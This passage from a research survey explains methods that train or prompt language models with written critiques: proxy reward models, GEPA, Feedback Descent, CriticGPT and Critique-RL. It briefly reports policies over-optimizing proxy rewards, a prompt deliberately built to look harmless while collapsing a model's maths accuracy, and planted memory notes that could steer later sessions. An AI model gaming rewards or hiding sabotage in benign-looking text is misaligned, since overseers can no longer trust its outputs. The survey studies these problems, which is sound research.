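4. Use the critiques to update the proxy, then resume training.

The method was tested in two settings, with a stronger model as the "expert" in each. Qwen3-8B, an open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on given topics, with Claude Opus 4.1 as its expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as its expert. No person judged the answers. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer and then gave the answer a score out of 100.

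Ye and Benton measure success by the performance gap recovered,

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{S_{\text{method}}-S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}}-S_{\text{start}}},$$

where each $S$ is an average score from the expert. $S_{\text{start}}$ belongs to the untrained policy, and $S_{\text{direct}}$ to a policy that trained on the expert's own score for every answer. Direct training raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering 35% of the gap means a gain of about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans. It took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements, more than any human expert could supply.

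The simplest proxy was the weak model itself, given the same grading instructions as the expert. Training against it led to over-optimization within a few hundred steps. Even the best checkpoint, which the team identified by consulting the expert, recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. The table compares this baseline with proxies that learned from critiques. Its savings figures are relative to the number of expert judgements used in direct training.

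| Proxy reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics drawn from critiques, in the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Graded examples for each task, in the prompt | About 35%, with about 5,000 judgements | No improvement |
| Fine-tuned on full critiques, smaller batches | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
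| Fine-tuned on full critiques, larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

### Prompts ran out of room, fine-tuning did not

To make a rubric, the expert model read ten answers along with its own critiques and the weak model's, then wrote grading instructions that a weak model could follow. The team generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time, compared the scores they produced with the expert's on 800 to 960 answers, and combined the best three. Every 50 training steps, the expert scored another 100 answers to detect over-optimization. Most of the expert's judgements were used for these comparisons and checks, and few were used to write the rubrics.

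In both settings, almost all of the gain from rubrics came in the first one or two updates, and for research plans the rubrics did no better than the plain weak model. The claim of 35% recovery with 30 times fewer judgements is accurate but flattering, because the weak model recovered 39% without any critiques in its prompt. Putting the same graded examples in the prompt for every task helped little. Choosing answers on which the proxy was inconsistent, or disagreed with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random. A prompt-optimization method, which rewrote the policy's instructions without changing its weights, recovered nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

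Fine-tuning the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. These proxies were more robust, so the team updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall. However, fine-tuning needs a large first batch of critiques. With a small one, the story proxy agreed with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning. The story version that used the fewest critiques started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. If a human expert needed ten minutes per story, the first batch alone would take 500 hours.

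A further experiment shows why fresh critiques matter. The team restarted training from the original story-writing policy, using proxies from different stages of the loop. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories, but only those also trained on critiques of later stories recovered the whole gap. Agreement at the start of training was therefore a poor guide to how long a proxy would remain useful.

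Ye and Benton's own analysis points the same way. To a first approximation, one training step changes the expert's average score by

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is the advantage computed from the proxy's scores. The expert's score should rise as long as the two judges tend to favour the same answers to a prompt. In practice, a related estimate based on gradients often predicted a rise while the score was falling. The team suggests that quality can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long, which a forecast for a single small step won't anticipate.

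### Critiques against scores alone

Ye and Benton also trained a story proxy to predict the expert's score directly, without its critique. This proxy learned from as many judgements as the version that recovered 100% of the gap. Each update restored its agreement with the expert on the current stories, but it became over-optimized again within 200 steps every time.

The two proxies differ in more than their training data. The one trained on critiques writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, while the score-only proxy gives a score immediately. Some of the difference in their results may come from reasoning before grading, which a model can do without having seen an expert's critique. A cleaner control would let a proxy write its own reasoning and reward it only for reaching the expert's score.

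Another variant gives stronger evidence that the text of the critique is itself useful. The team showed the proxy the expert's critique without its score, had it write its own assessment, and then fine-tuned it to produce that assessment without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as a version that also showed the score, so the score seemed to add nothing beyond the critique.

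The results come from two tasks and only one or two training runs per method. Claude Opus both supplied the critiques and judged the final answers, so a high score shows that the policy learned to write answers that Claude Opus rates highly. It is unknown whether readers would enjoy the stories more. The team also did not compare critiques with ordinary votes.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

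A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if its verdict matches a human vote and 0 if it doesn't. This setup is close to the control missing from the story experiment, since the model reasons in words but its reward depends only on the verdict.

When there are only two possible verdicts, a model will often be right by luck. If it understands 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will get 80% of the verdicts right, and a quarter of those correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Training then reinforces the bad reasons along with the good ones. This seldom happens in mathematics, because a wrong argument rarely leads to the correct number.

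*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences, to estimate how often a model's correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialized 7-billion-parameter reward model. A critique counted as flawed if its main points didn't match those of a human critique. These figures may be too high, because a critique that identified a real fault the annotator had missed would also count as flawed.

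The team's remedy is to reward critiques that resemble human ones. A language model extracts the core points from both critiques and calculates an F1 score, which is high only if the generated critique covers the human's points and adds few others. The reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,}\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and F1}>0.5,\\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and F1}\le 0.5,\end{cases}$$

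where $\lambda$ is at most 1. Suppose a person's critique of the dog summary has two points, the missing lease and the wrong length of stay. A reward model that mentions only the lease gets an F1 of 0.67 and earns the bonus. If it mentions the lease and also complains about the tone, its F1 is 0.5 and it gets no bonus. A measure that ignored the extra points would encourage the model to list every complaint it could think of.

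This check depends on the human critique. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini, the model used in training, correctly judged whether a critique was sound 86% of the time when it could compare the core points with those of a human critique, but 49% of the time when it had to judge directly.

Most vote datasets contain no critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for pairs without a human critique. They kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed. They needed MetaRM because giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus at all.

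On seven benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better answer, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.4% (the paper prints 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores), compared with 61.6% for a model trained the same way without the critique reward. The effect on a policy looked larger. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, a policy trained with the new reward model won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only model, and lost 39%. Four language models judged the comparisons, and the lead ranged from about 6 points with two of them to 23 with another.

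### A critic for the critic

In *EnGRICH*, a method published in October 2026, the human critiques supply more than a similarity score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train a MetaCritic with two parts. One part reads a pair of answers and lists the key points that a good critique of them should cover. The other checks a critique against the list and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of points with these labels, the critique scores

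$$\text{Keypoint-F1}=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. This score raises the reward only when the verdict is right, as in Wang and colleagues' method.

The labels also help when every sampled verdict is wrong, which would otherwise leave GRPO with no learning signal. The reward model then revises one of its failed critiques using the list and labels, but not the correct verdict. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed critique, and training makes the model more likely to produce the revision without the list and labels.

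The training data contained 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 had human critiques. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was as follows, in percent:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Similarity to human critiques, with MetaRM | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Wang and colleagues' method made almost no difference to accuracy in this test. Li and colleagues ran it with other models and less than half as much data, so the original gain of 1.9 points may still be real, but it doesn't appear to be robust.

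EnGRICH's gain depends on extending the critiques to the other 48,000 pairs. Using the MetaCritic only on pairs with human critiques lowered Gemma's average to 67.4%, no better than training on verdicts. For the remaining pairs, the part that lists key points learns from the votes. EnGRICH also used a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, to convert the human critiques into lists of points, while the verdict-only baseline had no such teacher.

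The best evidence that the critiques helped is an experiment that kept all 60,000 votes and varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000. Accuracy and critique quality both improved as critiques were added, though each added critique also brought more of the teacher's annotations. The Keypoint-F1 reward also made the reward model's reasons sounder. With Gemma, 17% of the model's correct verdicts had flawed critiques, compared with 26% without that reward.

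A small Qwen policy also did better when trained with EnGRICH's reward model than with the verdict-only one. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, its score rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with EnGRICH's model and fell to 83.7% with the verdict-only model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, its score rose from 15.2% to 21.4% with EnGRICH's model and to 19.2% with the verdict-only model.

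### Attaching the critique to words in the answer

*Text2Grad* keeps the location of each fault when it turns a critique into rewards. GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer and then quotes the spans that it considers good or poor. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to do the same and serves as the reward model. Each token $y_t$ receives a reward $\delta_t$ of +1 in a good span, −1 in a poor span and 0 elsewhere, which gives the update

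$$\sum_t\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the critic points out that the dog is staying for a week, the words "for a month" get −1, while a correct phrase such as "keep her dog" may get +1. The full method feeds these rewards into PPO, which passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens. With a typical discount of 0.95 per token, a word ten tokens before "month" receives about 60% of the penalty.

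Converting critiques to numbers loses much of what the critic wrote. The penalty on "month" makes that word less likely but leaves out the correction, "week", so the policy has to find the right word by sampling it. The score also omits how serious each error is, since fatal and trivial errors both get −1.

Omissions are a bigger problem, because the reward model has no span to mark for a critique such as "It leaves out the lease." In one example from the paper, GPT-4o criticizes a summary for omitting a writer's fear of rejection, then marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor spans. These phrases may be less important than the missing fact, but the critique doesn't identify them as errors. This is a serious limitation for summaries, since most of the critiques that Scheurer and colleagues collected concerned missing information.

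The Llama reward model also reproduces GPT-4o's marks imperfectly. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4o had marked only 58% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor, and the reward model found 43% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. It did much better on code, with 84% and 71%, perhaps because a bug is usually in a specific location.

Despite these losses, the method did better than the others on all three kinds of task. ROUGE-L, scored here out of 100, measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one. The code column shows the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across four benchmarks, and AlpacaEval gives a win rate on general instructions.

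| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with one reward per answer | 26.2 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| DPO | 22.4 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| ILF | 25.9 | 62.3 | 30.1 |
| *Text2Grad*, spans marked without written reasoning | 27.5 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| *Text2Grad* | 29.1 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

The table also includes a comparison of ILF with PPO, which the original ILF studies lacked. ILF roughly matched PPO on summaries and code but did worse on general instructions. However, the team was testing its own method against both, and may have tuned them less carefully than their inventors would have.

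Labelling more tokens did not improve training. When the team labelled about 70% of the tokens in a summary instead of about 30%, ROUGE-L fell to 19.6, because many of the extra labels were on words that carried little meaning.

The most informative comparison is with the version of *Text2Grad* that omits written reasoning. In that version, GPT-4o marked the spans without first explaining what was good or bad about the answer, and the resulting policy did worse than PPO on code and general instructions. Because the policy receives only numerical rewards in both versions, the written critique probably helped by leading GPT-4o to choose better spans.

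## Changing the prompt instead of the weights

A developer can also put the lesson about the lease into the summarizer's prompt, where it applies to every later post, without training the model. This makes the prompt a language-space policy. An optimizer can't compute the gradient of a score with respect to a sentence, but it can use critiques to choose its edits to the prompt.

Two earlier systems established this approach. In Reflexion (2023), an agent writes notes on what went wrong in one attempt and reads them before the next. Tayal and colleagues cite its 91% success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, as an early sign of what verbal feedback could do. TextGrad (2024) passes written criticism backwards through a chain of model calls, imitating the way gradients pass through a neural network.

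### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, applies the idea to systems with several prompts, such as a program that searches for documents, summarizes them and searches again. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, write $\Pi$ for all the prompts in such a system $\Phi$ and $\Theta$ for all its weights, and look for

$$\max_{\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)}\big[\mu\big(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m\big)\big]\quad\text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts}.$$

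Here $\mu$ scores the output between 0 and 1, $m$ is whatever the scorer needs (a known answer, for instance), and a rollout is one run of the system together with its score. GRPO would adjust $\Theta$ instead. GEPA works as follows:

1. Divide the training examples into a feedback set and a comparison set. Start a pool that contains only the original prompts.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool and one of its prompts, taking the prompts in rotation.
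3. Run the candidate on three examples from the feedback set. Record its reasoning, its tool calls, its scores and any text the scorer produces, such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements.
4. Show this record and the current prompt to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes new instructions.
5. Run the revised candidate on the same three examples. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on the whole comparison set.
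6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average on the comparison set.

The choice in step 2 matters a great deal. Suppose the pool holds three prompts for the summarizer, with these invented scores on four posts:

| Prompt | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Adds "State the obstacle" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
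| Adds "Copy lengths of time exactly" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

A greedy optimizer would always edit the second prompt and might never rediscover the lesson about time. GEPA keeps every prompt that is best, or tied for best, on at least one post, then drops any that another prompt equals or beats on every post, which removes the original prompt. It then chooses which remaining prompt to edit, with probability proportional to the number of posts on which that prompt leads, so it edits the second prompt 60% of the time and the third 40%. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 for the greedy rule.

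### Six tasks against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B. HotpotQA and HoVer require several rounds of document search, IFBench tests whether the model follows precise instructions, and PUPA requires useful answers that don't leak private details to an outside model. Scores are out of 100, and GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
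|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average lead is 5.9 points, but nearly all of it comes from the two search tasks. On the other four, the lead averages 0.7 points.

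The headline claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" compares the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt on IFBench with GRPO's entire budget. GRPO had learned nothing useful on that benchmark and finished a point below the original prompts. When all of GEPA's rollouts are counted, it used about a sixth as many as GRPO on average, which is still a large saving. GEPA used most of its rollouts to compare candidates and few to produce feedback.

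The search tasks suited prompt editing because the original prompts contained so little instruction. One of them read, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's replacement includes instructions to use the second search to find documents the first one missed, and to avoid rephrasing the question. Qwen3-8B could evidently write such searches once the prompt described the task. The feedback also helped because it listed the documents the system had not yet found, whereas GRPO received only a number.

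Prompt editing also works on models whose weights can't be accessed. On the same tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 at a cost of $86. TextGrad reached 59.1.

### Feedback Descent

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, use a simpler loop that keeps a single best text $x^*$. A model reads $x^*$ and all the comments so far, then proposes a new version $x$. An evaluator compares the two:

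$$E(x,x^*)\to(p,\,r),$$

where $p$ is 1 if the new version wins, and $r$ explains why the winner is better and how to improve it. The loop stores $r$ whichever text wins, so a failed proposal still adds to what the model knows. TextGrad, by contrast, works only from the latest version.

The name alludes to gradient descent. A search that can only compare two points has to try many directions, and the number grows quickly with the dimension of the space, while a gradient gives the direction to move. Lee and colleagues prove that comments which reliably point towards improvement would remove this dependence on dimension. They offer the proof as motivation, since real comments can contradict one another and texts don't form a smooth space.

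In two of their three tests, the text being revised was the answer itself. In the first, models wrote code for pictures in several styles. After five rounds, the pictures nearly always beat ones that the same models drew from a single prompt, even when that prompt included the judge's criteria. GPT-5-mini both supplied the comments and compared the pictures, so the test measures how well the pictures match GPT-5-mini's judgments. In the second, the loop designed molecules for six protein targets and found some that scored above the 99.9th percentile of a database of more than 260,000 compounds. The score combined predicted binding with drug-likeness, and nobody made the molecules. Both results came from search, so the loop has to start over for each new picture or molecule.

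Only the third test changed a policy. On four of GEPA's tasks, Feedback Descent's prompts averaged 62.4 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 61.3 for GEPA and 51.1 for GRPO. With GPT-4.1 Mini, they averaged 66.6, compared with 67.0 for GEPA. Feedback Descent achieved these scores even though it always edits its current best text, the same greedy rule that halved GEPA's gain. Keeping a long record of comments may therefore be another way to avoid getting stuck. Its lead over GRPO is not independent evidence, however, because Lee and colleagues took the GRPO scores from the GEPA study.

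### Policy iteration in words

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, make a more ambitious claim, that the main equations of reinforcement learning have counterparts in language. An earlier version, also titled *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024), presented these counterparts as a model of how people make decisions. The central quantity in the usual theory is the value $V_\pi(s)$, the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma<1$ per step. It satisfies the Bellman equation

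$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V_\pi(s')\big],$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy takes and $s'$ is the state that follows. Feng and colleagues replace the number with a written assessment $V^L_\pi(s)$, such as "two moves from the goal, but a wall blocks the direct route". Their version of the equation is

$$V^L_\pi(s)\approx G_1\Big(\big\{G_2\big(d_i,\,V^L_\pi(s'_i)\big)\big\}_{i=1}^{K}\Big).$$

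The text $d_i$ describes what happened on the $i$-th of $K$ short trials. The prompt $G_2$ replaces the plus sign and has the language model combine $d_i$ with the assessment of the state that followed. The prompt $G_1$ replaces the average and has the model merge the $K$ results into one. Another prompt has the model read the assessments of the available actions and choose one, instead of picking the highest number.

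Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The experiments cover different parts of this cycle:

| Game | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two mazes | Prompts for GPT-4o-mini | Average reward rose from −27.3 to −11.2 and from −27.1 to −12.2 |
| Breakthrough, a board game, on a 5×5 board | Weights of an 8-billion-parameter evaluator | Over 85% accuracy at naming the side with the advantage; 61% for the best prompted model |
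| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | Weights of an 8-billion-parameter player and evaluator | Win rate rose from about 0.4 to 0.9, above a player trained with PPO |
| FrozenLake, a grid with holes to avoid | The same two sets of weights | Faster and steadier improvement than RAGEN, a reinforcement learning method for language agents |

The maze experiment is the only one of these that leaves the weights unchanged. Its agent looks ahead afresh at every position and keeps no written lessons from one game to the next, so the method is closer to search than to an edited policy. The trials also follow random moves, so the assessments describe a random player, and the agent improves on that player only once. In tic-tac-toe, the cycle repeats. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model merged the assessments and chose the improved moves for the smaller models to imitate, an advantage that PPO didn't have.

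The cycle can be described as policy iteration in language, but that description is not a theorem. With exact numerical values, picking the best-valued action can't lower the value of any state, and repeated evaluation converges because each pass multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. Written assessments have no fixed order and no measure of distance, so neither proof applies to them.

In one of the team's own maze examples, the model misjudges a blocked move. The agent stands at (5, 7), with walls directly above and below it, and the goal is at (8, 6), at least four moves away. The model's evaluation, based on the trials, states that the wall blocks a move down, yet rates that move favourably and predicts reaching the goal within two more steps. In the real Bellman equation, a blocked move would only waste a turn. For tic-tac-toe, the team had to restrict the system's choices to moves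 the player often sampled, because the evaluator made up assessments of moves it had never seen. They also had to train the evaluator on data from several rounds so that it retained what it had learned in earlier ones.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Two studies from 2026 contradict the GEPA result. Song and colleagues found that Feedback Descent barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's performance on logic puzzles, while GRPO clearly improved it. Ye and Benton tried a prompt optimizer modelled on GEPA. It recovered a quarter of the available improvement in research plans and none in stories.

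| | Agrawal and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Ye and Benton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B for stories, Claude Haiku 4.5 for plans |
| Tasks | Document search, instructions, privacy, mathematics | Puzzles, mathematics, writing | Stories, research plans |
| Prompt optimizer | GEPA | Feedback Descent | Modelled on GEPA |
| Ahead overall | Prompt edits | Weight updates | Weight updates |

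How much a better prompt helps depends on the task, because a prompt can explain the task but can't give the model practice. HotpotQA's bare instructions lacked guidance that a paragraph could supply. On the Shortest Path puzzles, Llama couldn't use even a critique of its own answer, so general advice in a prompt was unlikely to help. GEPA lost only in competition mathematics, where practice presumably matters more, though by only about two problems out of 30.

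The results for fiction don't fit this explanation. Feedback Descent nearly doubled Llama's story score and beat GRPO, but prompt optimization did not improve Qwen3-8B's stories. In both studies, a model of about 8 billion parameters wrote the stories and a model judged them. The studies differed in the policy, the judge, the starting prompt and the optimizer, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

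GRPO may have had too little training in the GEPA study. Agrawal and colleagues note that comparable projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and Ye and Benton's direct training used about 100,000 judged answers. The GEPA study's GRPO runs mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for 500 steps. The team reports accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps, the weights changed only 25 times. However, the team tried several settings by hand, and the gap between GRPO and GEPA was similar when they trained all the weights on a version of HoVer. Running both methods until neither improves would show whether GRPO needed more training.

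In Ye and Benton's study the imbalance was reversed, since the prompt optimizer had only hundreds to thousands of expert judgements. But a shortage of judgements can't fully explain why prompt optimization recovered none of the improvement. With about 3,000 judgements, their rubrics recovered up to 35% of the improvement in stories when GRPO updated the policy's weights.

A stronger base model may follow detailed instructions better and so gain more from prompt changes. GEPA gained 12.2 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 9.6 with Qwen3-8B, and in Ye and Benton's study Haiku gained and Qwen didn't. The second comparison is weak evidence because the tasks also differed.

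GEPA edits the prompt using written feedback, while GRPO trains the weights using a score, so comparing the two can't show which difference explains GEPA's advantage. The GEPA study also tested MIPROv2, which edits prompts by searching for instructions and worked examples that score well, without using critiques. With a budget similar to GEPA's, it averaged 47.8, close to GRPO's 48.9. This suggests that GEPA's advantage came more from the written feedback than from leaving the weights unchanged. The missing test is to give the same feedback to a method that trains the weights, such as Song and colleagues' self-distillation, on HotpotQA and HoVer.

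The kind of task would explain most of these results, but this is still a conjecture. If it is right, GRPO would catch up on document search if it started from a prompt that explained the task.

### What a readable policy offers, and where it stops

A prompt is much easier to inspect than a change to billions of weights. If the summarizer starts mentioning leases where there are none, a developer can look for the line responsible and delete it. GEPA also records which candidate each revision came from, so a developer can go back to an earlier version. A prompt written for one model can also work on another. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points without further changes, whereas weight updates made for Qwen can't be loaded into GPT-4.1 Mini.

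However, people who can read a prompt can't always predict its effects. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find wording that lowers scores without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt had trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins between ordinary instructions, and a reviewer would have found it odd but harmless. But it lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

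Combining good prompt edits doesn't always improve results. A variant of GEPA merges prompts from two successful lines of revision. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's IFBench score from 38.6 to 28.2, well below the score with the original prompts.

Prompt length is another limit, because the model has to process the whole prompt on every call, and a prompt that grows with every correction will eventually fill the context window. A memory that retrieves only the relevant notes postpones this problem but adds others. Tayal and colleagues warn that errors in notes carry over to later tasks, that old notes mislead when circumstances change, and that an attacker who plants a note can influence later sessions.

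How much a prompt can add to a model's abilities depends on whether what the model lacks can be written down. GPT-4o's programs for a new AMD chip used on average only 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity, even after ten rounds of revision. GEPA's feedback included passages from technical manuals, chosen according to the errors that occurred. With a single prompt that GEPA built using this feedback, GPT-4o's programs reached 27% under the same revision procedure. GPT-4o had lacked facts about the chip, which a prompt can supply. It is less clear what one could write in a prompt to help Llama find a route through a grid.

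Developers can change both the prompt and the weights. Soylu, Potts and Khattab argued in 2024 that fine-tuning and prompt optimization work better together, and Ziems and colleagues (2025) combined prompt optimization with GRPO for systems with several modules. Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO code from that project, but they compared GRPO with GEPA instead of combining them. Ye and Benton's rubric method (2026) does combine the two kinds of change, using critiques to rewrite the judge's prompt while GRPO changes the policy's weights. A developer could also use GEPA to find a good prompt and then use self-distillation to train the model to behave the same way without it. The model would no longer have to process a long prompt, but the developer could no longer undo a lesson by deleting a line from the prompt.

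## Where critiques come from, and what happens when they are wrong

All of these methods need someone or something to write the comment about the lease. A paid annotator can write it, or a disappointed user, or another model. For code, a test or a compiler can report a fault without anyone reading the program. These sources differ in what they cost, how often they are right and which faults they can detect:

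| Source | Cost | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators and experts | From about 3 minutes for a Reddit summary to about 50 for a program | They invent few faults but overlook many | Any task they understand, one answer at a time |
| Users in conversation | Free to collect, but hard to extract | Noisy, and often a matter of one person's taste | Whatever people use the model for, though few conversations contain a correction |
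| Models | As little as $0.001 per answer | They find more faults than annotators and invent more | Any text, except for errors the model takes to be correct |
| Tests, compilers and other tools | Cheap to run, often expensive to set up | Reliable about what happened, less so about the cause | Only what a program can check |

### Models that help people find faults

Two OpenAI studies of earlier models tested whether model-written critiques help human judges. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned a model to summarize passages and criticize summaries. Labellers then listed as many faults in a summary as they could, and those who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more than those who saw none.

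To check whether the labellers had accepted false criticism, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of their criticisms that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without). However, most of the additional faults they found were minor.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-class critic. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered program. Knowing each bug's location made the critiques easier to rank. Contractors agreed with each other less often when they compared critiques of unaltered programs, and the critics trained on those comparisons were worse.

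CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time.

The model also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Catches and false alarms tended to rise together, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug. The team therefore sampled 28 critiques per program and picked one by its reward-model score plus a bonus for each complaint. A larger bonus means fewer missed bugs and more false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms.

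A test on ChatGPT's training data gives a rough idea of how often CriticGPT's objections mattered. The team ran the model on answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. People then reviewed the answers it had flagged. In 24% of these cases, the critique revealed a problem that led the reviewer to lower the rating substantially. The other 76% of objections were minor, mistaken or unconvincing. By comparison, second reviewers working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% and 6% are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, and reading a critique may itself lower a rating.

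Neither study tested whether a policy trained on the improved judgements would give better answers. McAleese and colleagues assumed it would, but warned that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases.

### Noticing a flaw without stating it

A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model write two summaries and comparing two methods of choosing between them. The first kept the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. The second had the model criticize both summaries, had people judge how valid and serious each criticism was, and kept the summary with the less serious criticism. If the first method picks better summaries, the model has detected flaws that its criticisms failed to describe.

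For summaries, the model's predictions of whether a flaw existed were a better guide than its critiques, and larger models did not close the gap. The team found a similar gap on a logic task, but the critiques were the better guide on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. Part of the gap for summaries may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws because, as the team points out, a model might recognize a careless labeller's writing style and predict a flaw without having found one.

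Where the gap exists, it weakens the argument that critiques carry more information than scores, because a model's score can reflect a flaw that is missing from its critiques.

### Rewarding a critic for the writer's improvement

Human ratings of critiques are expensive, so some later methods reward a critic for its effect on the writer. The writer drafts an answer $y$, the critic comments, and the writer produces a revision $y'$. A checker gives each answer a reward $r$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three rewards for the critic on school mathematics problems:

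- $r(y')$, the correctness of the revision.
- $r(y')-r(y)$, the improvement over the draft.
- 1 for a wrong draft corrected, 0.2 for a right draft kept right, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. The writer changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it also corrected few errors. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so the writer corrected more errors but kept changing right answers to wrong ones. In every case the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

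None of the three rewards directly measures whether the critic's verdict is correct. A critic that calls a correct draft wrong still gets full reward for the revision if the writer ignores it, while one that correctly spots an error gets nothing if the writer can't fix it. The first two rewards also give the critic the same objective, because the draft is already written when the critic comments, so subtracting the draft's reward doesn't change which critique is best.

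The third reward encourages the critic to object too often. Suppose an objection leads the writer to correct half of the wrong drafts and spoil half of the right ones. With the first reward, the critic should object only when the draft is more likely wrong than right. With the third, spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, so the critic should object whenever the chance of an error is above one in six.

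Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards only the verdict, with 1 for judging correctly whether the draft is right. The second rewards the revision as well:

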